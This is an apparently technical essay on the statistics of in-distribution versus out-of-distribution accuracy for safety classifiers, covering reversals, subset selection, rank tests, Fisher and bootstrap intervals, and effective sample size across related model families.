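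They repeated this with satellite images, using over 400 models and a dataset in which the region was a clue to the label. When they added label noise with probability 0.5 and the models memorised it, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when models trained on noisy labels did not fit them all, for example because training stopped early.

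A shortcut in the data was not enough to cause a reversal here, so it would be a mistake to take the example with prompt style too literally. When the labels were clean, the better models probably also learned more of the stable features, which would raise both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues back this up with a theorem about a linear classifier with weights ŵ. The correct label depends only on signal features, which the shift doesn't touch. The shift adds random amounts, with mean νᵢ and spread σ, to nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. Say the classifier uses k of these nuisance features. The theorem assumes that:

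- each of the k weights has a size between τ and M;
- on average, the shift pushes against the weights, so that −Σŵᵢνᵢ / Σ|ŵᵢ| is at least some positive number γ;
- no input gets a positive score above τγk, so the classifier has only a limited margin of safety.

Then, for any input that the classifier labels positive, the probability that the shift flips the label is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

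and C is the largest positive score. As an illustration, take τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10. With 25 nuisance features in use, the shift flips the label at least 12% of the time. With 100, it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

The signal features can't explain wrong labels, so a classifier has to use nuisance features to fit them, which increases k. A larger training set with the same proportion of wrong labels contains more of them to fit. In simulations, Sanyal and colleagues found that more data always raised ID accuracy, but it lowered OOD accuracy when there was label noise.

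The theorem gives a lower bound on errors, not a correlation. It applies only when the shift pushes against the classifier, as jailbreaks are meant to. Training sets for safety classifiers surely contain some wrong labels too, but whether a classifier memorises them depends on how developers train it.

### Whether benchmarks contain the right shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks show a line, even though reversals are possible, because most of the shifts in them leave shortcuts working. A model that relies on a shortcut then does well on both the ID and the OOD data, so these benchmarks can't show whether a model avoids shortcuts, which is what researchers use them to test.

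An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the shift in a useful benchmark must reverse the non-causal correlations between features and labels, or make them sufficiently noisy. They show that benchmarks with such a reversal don't have a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In the prompt-style example, the harsh shift meets the condition but the mild one doesn't. The later work derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts. It also audits datasets from two standard collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and finds that ID and OOD accuracy still have a strong positive correlation on most leading OOD datasets.

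This is a good argument against the common view that the lines are evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. A line would also appear if every model used shortcuts and those shortcuts still worked on the out-of-distribution test.

The claim that benchmarks are misspecified if their ID and OOD scores fall on a line is a weaker argument against using ID scores to predict OOD scores, because whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on what it's for. Stanford HAI reports the recommendation that researchers prioritise benchmarks without such a line. That makes sense for comparing methods meant to remove shortcuts. But anyone who wants to know how often real shifts break the line can't exclude the benchmarks that have one, because that guarantees the answer. Teney and colleagues found the opposite selection bias in studies that keep only models with high ID scores.

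### Reversals inside a single test set

OOD accuracy on a whole test set can rise linearly with in-distribution accuracy even if models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on some of the examples. For example, suppose the five invented families are tested on 1,000 OOD prompts, 200 of which are jailbreaks. The numbers below give the same overall OOD accuracies as before.

| Family | ID accuracy | 200 jailbreaks | 800 other prompts | All 1,000 prompts | If 70% were jailbreaks |
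|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 60% | 61.3% | 61% | 60.4% |
| B | 87% | 55% | 68.8% | 66% | 59.1% |
| C | 90% | 55% | 66.3% | 64% | 58.4% |
| D | 93% | 45% | 80.0% | 73% | 55.5% |
| E | 95% | 40% | 87.5% | 78% | 54.3% |

The Pearson correlation with ID accuracy is 0.92 over all 1,000 prompts but about −0.95 on the jailbreaks alone. If jailbreaks made up 70% of the prompts, the ranking would be the exact reverse of the ID ranking, even though only the mix of prompts would have changed.

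Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups of examples in real test sets. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table of which models got which OOD examples right. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights step by step to minimize the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the chosen subset size. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset.

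The table gives the largest subset they report for each dataset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Share of the OOD set | Pearson, full set | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another source | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
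| VLCS (photographs) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For the chest X-rays, they also give −0.60 for a subset of the same size, so the exact figure is uncertain. CivilComments is the closest of these to what a safety classifier does, since the models label online comments as toxic or not. The relation is almost perfectly positive over the full set but almost perfectly negative on nearly half of the comments.

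### Does a search for a negative correlation always find one?

OODSelect searches thousands of examples for a subset with a negative correlation, so it could find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose each subset, 20% to tune the method, and the remaining 20% to compute the correlations they report. A subset that merely exploited the lucky and unlucky guesses of the models used to choose it shouldn't keep a negative correlation for other models. Random subsets had a positive correlation.

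Models with similar architectures could still share quirks, so they also put each architecture family entirely on one side of the split. For example, ResNets could help choose the subset or test it, but not both. This changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion. Their example is the chest X-rays, which is their strongest case.

They also checked whether the subsets are meaningful. In Terra Incognita, the examples left out tend to resemble the training data, such as bobcats in the centre of a daylight photo, while the selected ones include half-hidden animals and infrared images. Among the chest X-rays, one group of pleural conditions appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. The share of patients with no finding was almost the same (39% and 38%). This rules out the explanation that the better ID models did worse on the subset just because it contained mostly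 healthy patients and those models report findings more readily.

Evidence that the selected subsets are meaningful is weaker elsewhere. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, but that isn't surprising when the same search runs on the same table. Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models describe what set the selected images apart. The descriptions included "extreme weather conditions" for PACS, where the OOD images are sketches, and "x-ray or radiographic" for a collection of everyday photographs. They acknowledge that the results of this approach were inconsistent.

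*ODP-Bench* (2025), which evaluates methods for predicting a model's OOD performance, offers some indirect support for this view. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups involve a strong shortcut. In the same kind of test with the categories of PACS as subgroups, where there is no strong shortcut, they no longer failed, and average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. So dividing a dataset into subgroups doesn't by itself make OOD performance unpredictable.

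The held-out test of the OODSelect results uses new models but the same examples, so it doesn't establish that the pattern would recur on new patients or new comments. For PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17, the Spearman correlation in the table is positive while the Pearson correlation is negative. This suggests that a minority of extreme models produces the negative Pearson value, although Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions hold with either measure.

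Wrong labels in the test data are another possible cause. In a task with two labels, a model that correctly reads a mislabelled image gets marked wrong, so better models score worse on such images. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against such explanations by reporting correlations near zero on the examples that most models got wrong. But if every model gets an example wrong, their results on it don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. On the 2,500 hardest images from hospital 5, their own Spearman correlation is −0.74, more negative than in any subset that OODSelect found there.

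A negative correlation on 77% of the images doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of the images, because a correlation doesn't depend on how steep the relation is. For example, accuracy on 5,000 X-rays might fall by 10 points from the model with the lowest ID accuracy to the one with the highest, while all models do equally well on another 50,000. Accuracy on the combined 55,000 then falls by only 0.9 points, but the correlation can still be −1.

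The reversals for the chest X-rays and CivilComments are probably real, since they appear in models that were not used in the search and under both measures of correlation. But they may not apply to models with other training data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on these tasks, the correlations on the selected images were positive, with the weakest for each dataset between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because neither the "ID" nor the OOD images are clearly in-distribution for such models. Similarly, a group of prompts on which one developer's better guard models do worse may not produce a reversal in another developer's guard models.

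## The view that a few model families cannot settle the question

The argument that a few model families can't settle how ID and OOD scores are related is mostly arithmetic, and the five invented families are enough to work through it. The calculation treats the families as independent, which overstates the evidence if they share a base model or training data.

### Counting the possible orders

The five families have a Spearman correlation of 0.9, because their ID and OOD rankings differ only in the order of B and C. To see how easily chance could produce this, suppose that ID scores are unrelated to OOD scores. Then all 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible OOD orders of the families are equally likely.

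One of the 120 orders matches the ID order exactly, with a correlation of 1. Four more differ from it by a single swap of neighbours (A with B, B with C, C with D or D with E) and have a correlation of 0.9. The rest have correlations of 0.8 or less. So 5 of the 120 orders have a correlation at least as high as the observed one, and the p-value is 5/120, or 0.042.

This is a permutation test. Online Statistics Education's *Rank Randomization for Association* applies it to another dataset with five pairs of values and a Spearman correlation of 0.9, and gets the same count, 5 out of 120. Kendall's coefficient also gives this count, because the same five orders are the only ones with at most one pair of families out of order.

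That p-value is one-sided, so it counts only strong positive correlations. Another five orders have a correlation of −0.9 or −1, so the two-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is significant only on the one-sided test.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test depends on what the researcher would have done with a strong negative correlation. Someone who would have dismissed it as bad luck can use the one-sided test. But some people think models with better in-distribution scores can do worse on shifted data, and they would have treated a correlation of −0.9 as a discovery. As long as a reversal is a serious possibility, the two-sided test is the fair choice.

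Testing several shifts and reporting the best one also makes a lucky order more likely. If the OOD orders under ten shifts were random and independent, the chance that at least one would have a correlation of 0.9 or higher is 1 − (115/120)¹⁰, or about 35%.

A perfect order and its exact reverse are each one of the n! possible orders of n families, so no rank test can give a two-sided p-value below 2/n!.

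| Families | Possible orders | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

A study of three or four families therefore can't get a significant two-sided result from ranks alone. With five, it needs a perfect order.

The correlation needed for significance falls quite quickly as families are added. The next table shows the lowest significant Spearman correlation for each number of families, taken from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. York's table lists one-sided levels, so a two-sided test at 5% uses its 2.5% column. Using the 5% column by mistake would make a correlation of 0.9 from five families look significant on a two-sided test.

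| Families | One-sided test, 5% | Two-sided test, 5% | Two-sided test, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 1.000 | impossible |
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 0.714 | 0.786 | 0.929 |
| 8 | 0.643 | 0.738 | 0.881 |
| 9 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.648 | 0.794 |

### Why the Pearson test gives a different answer

The standard test of a Pearson correlation turns r into

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

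and compares it with a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For the five families, r is 0.919 and t is 4.04, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. So the same five families are significant on this test and not on the rank test.

Much of the difference arises because a rank test does not use the sizes of the gaps between scores. B and C are out of order by only two points of OOD accuracy, which is a small deviation for Pearson correlation but a full swap in a rank test.

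In a permutation test on Pearson's r, only two of the 120 ways to pair the actual ID scores with the actual OOD scores give an r of 0.919 or more: the real pairing and the one that puts B and C in order. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/120, or 0.017. Three other pairings give an r of −0.919 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is 5/120, or 0.042. The rest of the gap, from 0.042 to 0.03, comes from the t-test's assumption that the scores are normally distributed, which five families are too few to check.

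Converting the accuracies to probits lowers the t-test's p-value further, to about 0.015, and leaves the rank test's at 0.083. A researcher who tries every method can therefore choose from p-values that differ by a factor of five. It's much better to pick the method before looking at the scores.

Using the sizes of the gaps can also weaken a result. In the example from Online Statistics Education, four of the five x values lie between 1.0 and 4.0 and the fifth is 11.0, and the pair containing 11.0 is slightly out of order. The Spearman correlation is 0.9, the same as for the invented families, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.39, with a t-test p-value of about 0.5.

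Software can add another error. SciPy, a Python library, uses the same t formula to calculate its default p-value for a Spearman correlation. According to its documentation, this p-value is accurate only for more than 500 observations. SciPy's tutorial *Spearman correlation coefficient* compares the approximation with an exact permutation test on seven liver samples. The approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.040 and the exact test gives 0.046, a difference too small to matter much.

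With five families, the approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.037 for the invented dataset, while the exact value is 0.083. The approximation is even worse for a perfect order, because t is infinite and the p-value is therefore zero, however few families there are. A study of four perfectly ordered families could report p < 0.001 when the exact two-sided value is 0.083. R's standard test avoids this by using exact values for fewer than ten observations, according to the documentation quoted in *simulate spearman*.

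### How much r varies by chance

A significant result is evidence of some relation, but it doesn't establish that the relation is strong. The line that Miller and colleagues found between ID and OOD accuracy is useful because models fall close to it, and testing whether the correlation is zero gives little information about how close they fall.

Even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores are unrelated, their correlation across a few model families can be far from zero by chance. The standard deviation of Spearman's correlation is then 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five families and 0.33 for ten. Pearson's correlation has the same standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. *Concentration inequalities for the sample correlation coefficient* (2024) simulated 10,000 samples of ten unrelated pairs and found a standard deviation of 0.33 for Pearson's correlation. With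 five families and unrelated, normally distributed scores, Pearson's r would be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 39% of the time.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) uses this figure to justify its sample of fifteen language models. The standard deviation for fifteen models is about 0.27, which the paper describes as small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. That's reasonable, but the goal is modest. Distinguishing a very strong relation from a moderate one is harder and requires a confidence interval.

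### The Fisher interval

An interval of r plus or minus about two standard deviations works badly for correlations. In large samples of normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of r is about (1 − ρ²)/√n, where ρ is the true correlation, so it depends on the number the researcher is trying to estimate. And since r can't exceed 1, its distribution is lopsided when ρ is high, with a long tail of low values.

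The statistician Ronald Fisher's solution was to convert r to a different scale,

z = atanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

The slope of atanh at ρ is 1/(1 − ρ²), which cancels the factor 1 − ρ², so the standard deviation of z hardly depends on ρ. This standard deviation is approximately 1/√(n − 3), and z is close to normally distributed, so the 95% interval on the new scale is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). Applying tanh to both ends converts the interval back to correlations.

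For the five invented families, z is 1.583 and its standard error is 1/√2, or 0.707. The interval for z runs from 0.197 to 2.969, so the interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.99. With three families, n − 3 is zero, so the Fisher interval is undefined.

The table gives the intervals for two values of r at various numbers of families.

| Families | Interval for r = 0.5 | Interval for r = 0.9 |
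|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.89 to 0.99 | −0.45 to 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 0.80 to 0.95 |

With four or five families, an r of 0.5 is compatible with almost any true correlation. An r of 0.9 from five families probably reflects a positive correlation, but its true value could be anywhere from negligible to nearly perfect. With ten families, the interval for a high r is much narrower, but an r of 0.5 still leaves the sign of the true correlation uncertain.

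The uncertainty from having only five families also applies to evidence for a reversal. An r of −0.5 has an interval from −0.96 to 0.68, so it doesn't establish that better ID models do worse on shifted data. A few families are weak evidence for or against the line.

### What an r of 0.92 rules out

Some values inside an interval fit the data better than others, but the interval doesn't show which. For normally distributed scores, an exact formula gives how probable each value of r is at a given true correlation. The results below show how probable an r of 0.919 from five families is at different true correlations, relative to a true correlation of 0.97.

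| True correlation | Relative probability of r = 0.919 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.02 |
| 0.97 | 1 |

The results from the five families are decent evidence against a strong reversal under the shift tested, but they can't reliably distinguish a strong correlation from a weaker one. They are slightly more probable if the true correlation is 0.7 than if it is 0.97. The difference matters a lot to a team choosing a safety classifier, because ID performance explains 94% of the variance in OOD performance across families at a correlation of 0.97, but only 49% at 0.7.

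Removing a single family can also change the correlation substantially. Without family E, r in the invented dataset falls to 0.86, and the confidence interval for the remaining four families runs from −0.58 to nearly 1.00. The exact two-sided p-value for their rank correlation is 0.33. If family C is removed instead, r rises to 0.99.

Adding a family can weaken the correlation even more. If a sixth family had the highest ID accuracy, 96%, but only 55% accuracy on the shifted data, r across all six would be 0.23. This is plausible, since classifiers that score well on familiar data sometimes fail badly on a particular kind of text.

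### Intervals for the rank coefficients

Fisher's formula needs an adjustment for Spearman and Kendall. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, propose that the standard error of atanh of a Spearman correlation θ is

√((1 + θ²/2)/(n − 3)).

This standard error is larger than Pearson's, by about 19% when θ is 0.9. For the five families, it is 0.84, which gives an interval from −0.17 to nearly 1.00. Unlike the Pearson interval, this interval includes zero, which is consistent with the exact two-sided p-value of 0.083.

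Bonett and Wright give an older approximation for Kendall's tau, √(0.437/(n − 4)), which is accurate only for coefficients below 0.8 in absolute value. The coefficient for the five families is at that limit, and its interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.98, about as wide as the Spearman interval.

With five observations, both rank intervals give only a rough idea of how strong a relation might be. Bonett and Wright tested their Spearman formula in simulations with 20 to 200 observations. For deciding whether there is any relation at all, the exact permutation test is more reliable at this sample size.

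### When the Fisher interval is too narrow

There is some disagreement about whether to use Fisher's interval on so few observations. Bonett and Wright cite a 1938 recommendation to use it for Pearson correlations only with 25 or more. But Kazemi and Jafari (2014), in *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient*, tested it on simulated samples as small as five. When the scores were normally distributed, Fisher's interval contained the true correlation close to 95% of the time at every sample size they tried. So the interval is wide at n = 5 because five points contain so little information, not because the formula is flawed.

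The assumption of normality is a bigger problem. Kazemi and Jafari also simulated scores with heavy tails, where extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. Fisher's interval then contained the true correlation about 93% of the time with five observations, 90% with ten and 87% with 25.

The interval gets less reliable with more data. Heavy tails make r vary more than the formula allows for, and more data doesn't correct the formula. With five observations, this has little effect because the interval is so wide. When the true correlation was zero, its average length was 1.54, while the full range from −1 to 1 has a length of 2.

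Coverage can be worse when the data have stronger skew and heavier tails. In simulations of such data with samples of 10 to 160, a nominal 95% Fisher interval contained the true correlation as little as 68% of the time.

Safety classifiers' scores could easily be far from normally distributed. Accuracies pile up near 100% on easy tests, and a test on shifted data may split the models into a group that handles the shift and a group that performs at chance. Two such clusters can produce a very high r even if ID scores don't predict how the models rank within either cluster.

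Rank-based methods are safer here. The permutation test doesn't require normally distributed data, because it only compares the observed pairing with other pairings of the same scores. *Testing the significance of a correlation with nonnormal data* (2012) compared 12 methods in two simulation studies. For samples of ten or fewer with extremely non-normal data, the permutation test often did better than the alternatives, including various bootstrap tests. For samples of 20 or more, transforming the data to a normal shape before calculating Pearson's r usually worked best.

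### Why the bootstrap breaks down with five families

The bootstrap is a popular way to avoid assumptions about the shape of the data. With five families, a researcher draws five at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and calculates r for the new set. After doing this thousands of times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the r values as the interval.

This works well in large samples, but five families allow only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, and many of them are degenerate. Five draws contain the same family five times, which leaves r undefined. Another 300 draws, or 9.6% of the total, contain exactly two distinct families, because there are 10 ways to choose the pair and 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways to fill five places using both. Two points always lie on a straight line, so r is exactly 1 or −1 in each of these 300 draws.

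In the invented dataset, the pair B and C has a correlation of −1 and the other nine pairs have a correlation of 1. More than 8% of all draws therefore have a correlation of 1, so the upper end of the 95% interval is exactly 1. The lower end, calculated from all possible draws, is 0.48.

The bootstrap gives a narrower interval than Fisher's method (0.48 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.99) without using any more information. It only resamples the five families in the study, so it can't account for a family unlike any of them, such as the sixth one that lowered r to 0.23.

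### Resampling test questions instead of models

Some bootstrap intervals, such as the one for judges of phone-operating agents, resample test questions instead of models. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes the alternatives for automatic evaluators of text summaries. Resampling the summarisation systems gives an interval for other systems on the same documents, and resampling both systems and documents gives an interval for new systems on new documents.

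Even the uncertainty from the documents alone can be large. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports an interval from −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between human judgements and ROUGE-2, an evaluator that counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference text. The paper suggests running the evaluator on the whole test set instead of only the documents that humans judged. This reduces the uncertainty and takes little effort, but there is no similarly easy way to produce more model families.

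*RehearsalBench* (2026) compares how 12 language models rank on a benchmark with how they rank on real changes at companies, and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The confidence interval depends on what is treated as the random sample. Resampling the real changes gives a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.50 to 0.92. If the 12 models were a random sample of independent models, Bonett and Wright's formula would give 0.67 to 0.98.

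The first interval applies to other company changes and the second to other models, so neither corrects the other. Leaving out two changes, both at US banks, lowered the correlation to 0.73.

*RehearsalBench* also illustrates what a dozen models can establish. Twelve models can be ordered in 479 million ways, so the study sampled 10,000 shuffles and got a one-sided p-value of 0.0002. If the models are reasonably independent, chance is not a plausible explanation for the agreement.

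### Do correlations need 250 observations?

People discussing small samples often cite a sample size of 250, which comes from Schönbrodt and Perugini's 2013 paper on personality research, *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* Applied literally to model families, that number would rule out practically every study of safety classifiers, so what they measured matters.

They imagined a researcher who recalculates the correlation after each new participant. In one of their real datasets, r was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after 274. They defined a correlation as stable once it enters a corridor around the true value and stays there as more participants join.

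To find out how many participants a correlation needs to stabilize, they simulated 100,000 studies for each of seven true correlations, with up to 1,000 participants per study. For a true correlation of 0.2 and a corridor of ±0.10, 80% of the studies were stable by 238 participants. They chose this case because the average published effect in personality and social psychology is a correlation of 0.21, and they rounded the result to a recommendation of about 250.

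Because of a misplaced parenthesis, the original code used a corridor with a fixed width in r, although the paper says the width is fixed on Fisher's z scale. In *corEvol*, the public repository with the corrected code, nicebread writes that the published results are correct for a corridor measured in r. The repository also gives results for the corridor the paper described.

| True correlation | Corridor of ±0.10 in r | Corridor of ±0.10 in z |
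|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 252 | 259 |
| 0.3 | 215 | 261 |
| 0.5 | 145 | 260 |
| 0.7 | 66 | 261 |

The last column is almost constant because the standard deviation of z barely depends on the true correlation. A corridor of ±0.10 in z also becomes very narrow in r when the correlation is strong. Around r = 0.7, it runs only from about 0.65 to 0.75. The authors argue in their correction that measuring the corridor in r is better, and most readers will surely find it easier to interpret.

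So the figure of about 250 still holds after the correction for weak correlations, but it is based on a stricter standard than most studies of model families need. Showing only that a strong relation is positive doesn't require knowing r to within 0.10, or being sure that r would stay there if more families were added. Correlations between ID and OOD scores are also often much stronger than 0.21, and the required number falls quickly as the correlation rises if the corridor is measured in r.

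Citing 250 as a general minimum for model families is therefore wrong. But the simulations don't support tiny samples either. Every simulated study started at 20 participants, so the method could not have produced a minimum below 20.

### When a few points are enough

People who believe in a linear relation can reply that the wide intervals are for correlations like 0.5 and 0.9. If the relation were nearly perfect, r would be much closer to 1, and even a few points would give a narrow interval.

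A small sample can be enough to show that a correlation is strong. Kazemi and Jafari give a real example from eleven urban school districts in the US, where the correlation between average fourth-grade maths and reading scores was 0.9755, with a Fisher interval from 0.905 to 0.994.

*HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) provides a similar case with AI models. It builds small versions of three large text-retrieval benchmarks and checks whether they rank models in the same order as the originals. On the English benchmark BEIR, the Spearman correlation across 19 models was 0.973, with an interval from 0.882 to 0.997. On the other two benchmarks, with 24 and 18 models, the intervals had lower ends of 0.915 and 0.912. These intervals come from resampling the models, so they do reflect how much the result depends on which models were included.

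However, a benchmark and a shortened version of it test almost the same thing, so their scores should correlate almost perfectly. An OOD test is designed to differ from the ID test. Tateno's results show that around 20 models can confirm a tight relation where one exists, but they give no reason to expect one under a distribution shift.

With five families, the reply works only if r is extremely high, because r has to be at least 0.993 for the lower end of the Fisher interval to reach 0.9. The five sizes of DeiT3 that Dünkel and colleagues tested had an r of 0.98, which would give an interval from 0.72 to nearly 1.00 if the sizes were independent. But they all belong to one family, so the uncertainty about other families is greater.

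If the true R² were 0.99 on the probit scale, five random families would produce an r as low as that of the invented families only about 3 or 4% of the time. Someone who believes the lines are very tight would have to attribute this low r to bad luck or measurement error, and couldn't also count the invented families as support.

Even an r of 1 would only be evidence about other families under the same shift. Across the five classifiers that relied on prompt style to different degrees, r was 1 under the mild shift and −1 under the harsh one.

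## Whether to count models or model families

The tests and intervals for the invented dataset used one safety classifier per family. Real studies often include several from the same family, because developers release models in different sizes and versions and other people fine-tune them. Suppose a study tests 30 classifiers, six from each of five families, and finds a correlation of 0.5 between ID and OOD accuracy. The two-sided p-value is 0.005 if the classifiers count as 30 independent data points, but 0.39 if they count as only five.

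The right count is usually between the number of models and the number of families. It depends on how alike the models in a family are and on what the study claims.

### Why related models score alike

Developers often build new models from the weights of an existing one, so the new models inherit what it learned, or failed to learn, from its pretraining data. If a base model can't read Base64, the safety classifiers built on it will probably all miss harmful requests in Base64. Developers also tend to reuse their training recipes and labelled examples. A safety classifier's labels reflect its developer's rules about what counts as harmful, so all of that developer's classifiers will score better on an OOD test set with similar rules.

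In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of shared base weights. They pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with the same data and recipe, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training text. They fine-tuned each model several times. On nearly all ID tests, any two fine-tuned models gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, and agreement was only 1–2% higher when both came from the same pretraining run. This gap was much larger on OOD test sets, so models with the same base weights may be more alike on shifted data than their ID results suggest.

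Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, measured how closely language models are related from the text they generate. They gave the models the beginnings of lines of mathematics or code and compared the first four characters of each continuation. They then used a formula from population genetics to turn the matches into a similarity score for each pair of models. They correctly reconstructed the family tree of five descendants of Mistral 7B from these scores alone. The developers of those five models had published their ancestry.

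They then used the similarity scores to predict how models do on six benchmarks. Because scores can be highly correlated within a family, they left out one family at a time, fitted the predictor on the others, and tested it on the one left out. The average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.68, and the predictions explained about 48% of the variance.

If a model's similarity to *other* families predicts its score, the families may not be independent, and five of them may carry less information than five unrelated points. But models can produce similar text without shared ancestry. Two strong models may continue a line of mathematics the same way because both get it right, so ancestry probably explains only part of the 0.68.

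### Resemblance depends on the test

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, looked at a different kind of resemblance: whether two models' scores would have risen or fallen together if a benchmark had drawn a different set of questions. Within 12 families of three to eight models each, the average correlation between such changes ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71. Between models from different providers, it was 0.50. Even unrelated models' scores move together to some extent, because some questions are hard for all of them.

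These numbers are not intraclass correlations (ICCs). An ICC is the share of the variance in scores that lies between families, so it is high when scores vary much less within families than between them. The scores of two sizes of the same model could rise and fall with the same changes in the questions and still be 20 points apart.

The correlations also vary a lot with how researchers calculate them. In one family of five fine-tuned Qwen models, the correlation was 0.90 across all individual questions but 0.46 for the overall score, which gave equal weight to two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU. GSM8K has less than a tenth of the questions, so chance affects its result more, and it contributed 91% of the variance in the overall score. The models were much less alike on GSM8K than on MMLU. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the overall score's correlation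 rose to 0.92.

Family resemblance also depends on the training method. In five groups of ordinary fine-tunes, the median correlation for the overall score ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. In a group trained by preference optimization, which barely changed the base model, it was 0.81. Researchers therefore have to estimate family resemblance from the ID and OOD scores they are analyzing rather than borrow a figure from another study.

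### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent points that would carry as much information as the study's related points. When all families are the same size, there is a simple formula for the effective sample size in a test of whether the correlation is zero.

Take N models in families of m, and rescale the ID scores x and the OOD scores y so that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation r is then roughly the average of the products xᵢyᵢ. If ID and OOD scores are unrelated, the variance of this average is

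Var(r) ≈ (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[xᵢxⱼ] · E[yᵢyⱼ],

where E means the expected value. There are three kinds of term in the sum:

- When i and j are the same model, the term is 1. There are N of these.
- When they are different models from the same family, the term is ICCx · ICCy, because the ICC is also the expected correlation between two members of a family. There are N(m − 1) of these.
- When they come from different families, the term is 0, assuming the families are independent.

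Adding these up gives

Var(r) ≈ (1 + (m − 1) · ICCx · ICCy) / N.

With n independent points, the variance would be about 1/n. The effective sample size is therefore

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ICCx · ICCy).

For five families of six models each, with both ICCs at 0.9, the effective sample size is 30 / (1 + 5 × 0.81), or about 6. The correlation needed for a significant two-sided result at the 5% level rises from 0.36 to 0.81. A researcher who ignored the families and used 0.36 would find a significant correlation about half the time even if ID and OOD scores were unrelated.

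The table shows how the answer for the same 30 models changes with the ICCs.

| ICC of ID scores | ICC of OOD scores | Effective sample size | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 30 | 0.36 |

In the last row, all 30 models count in full even though ID scores within each family are almost the same, because family resemblance inflates the correlation only if it affects both scores. If OOD scores vary as much within a family as they do in general, each model is a new observation of OOD performance. The 100 BERT runs that McCoy and colleagues trained came close to this on one kind of sentence.

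Testing more models from the same families soon stops helping. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of families divided by ICCx · ICCy. With five families and both ICCs at 0.9, that limit is 6.2, so even 500 models would give an effective sample size of only about six.

The formula is most useful as a warning, because the ICCs are hard to estimate from five families. If scores are normally distributed, an estimated ICC of 0.5 from five families of six models each has a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.91. The 30 models would count as 27 independent data points if both true ICCs were 0.15, but as only about six if both were 0.91.

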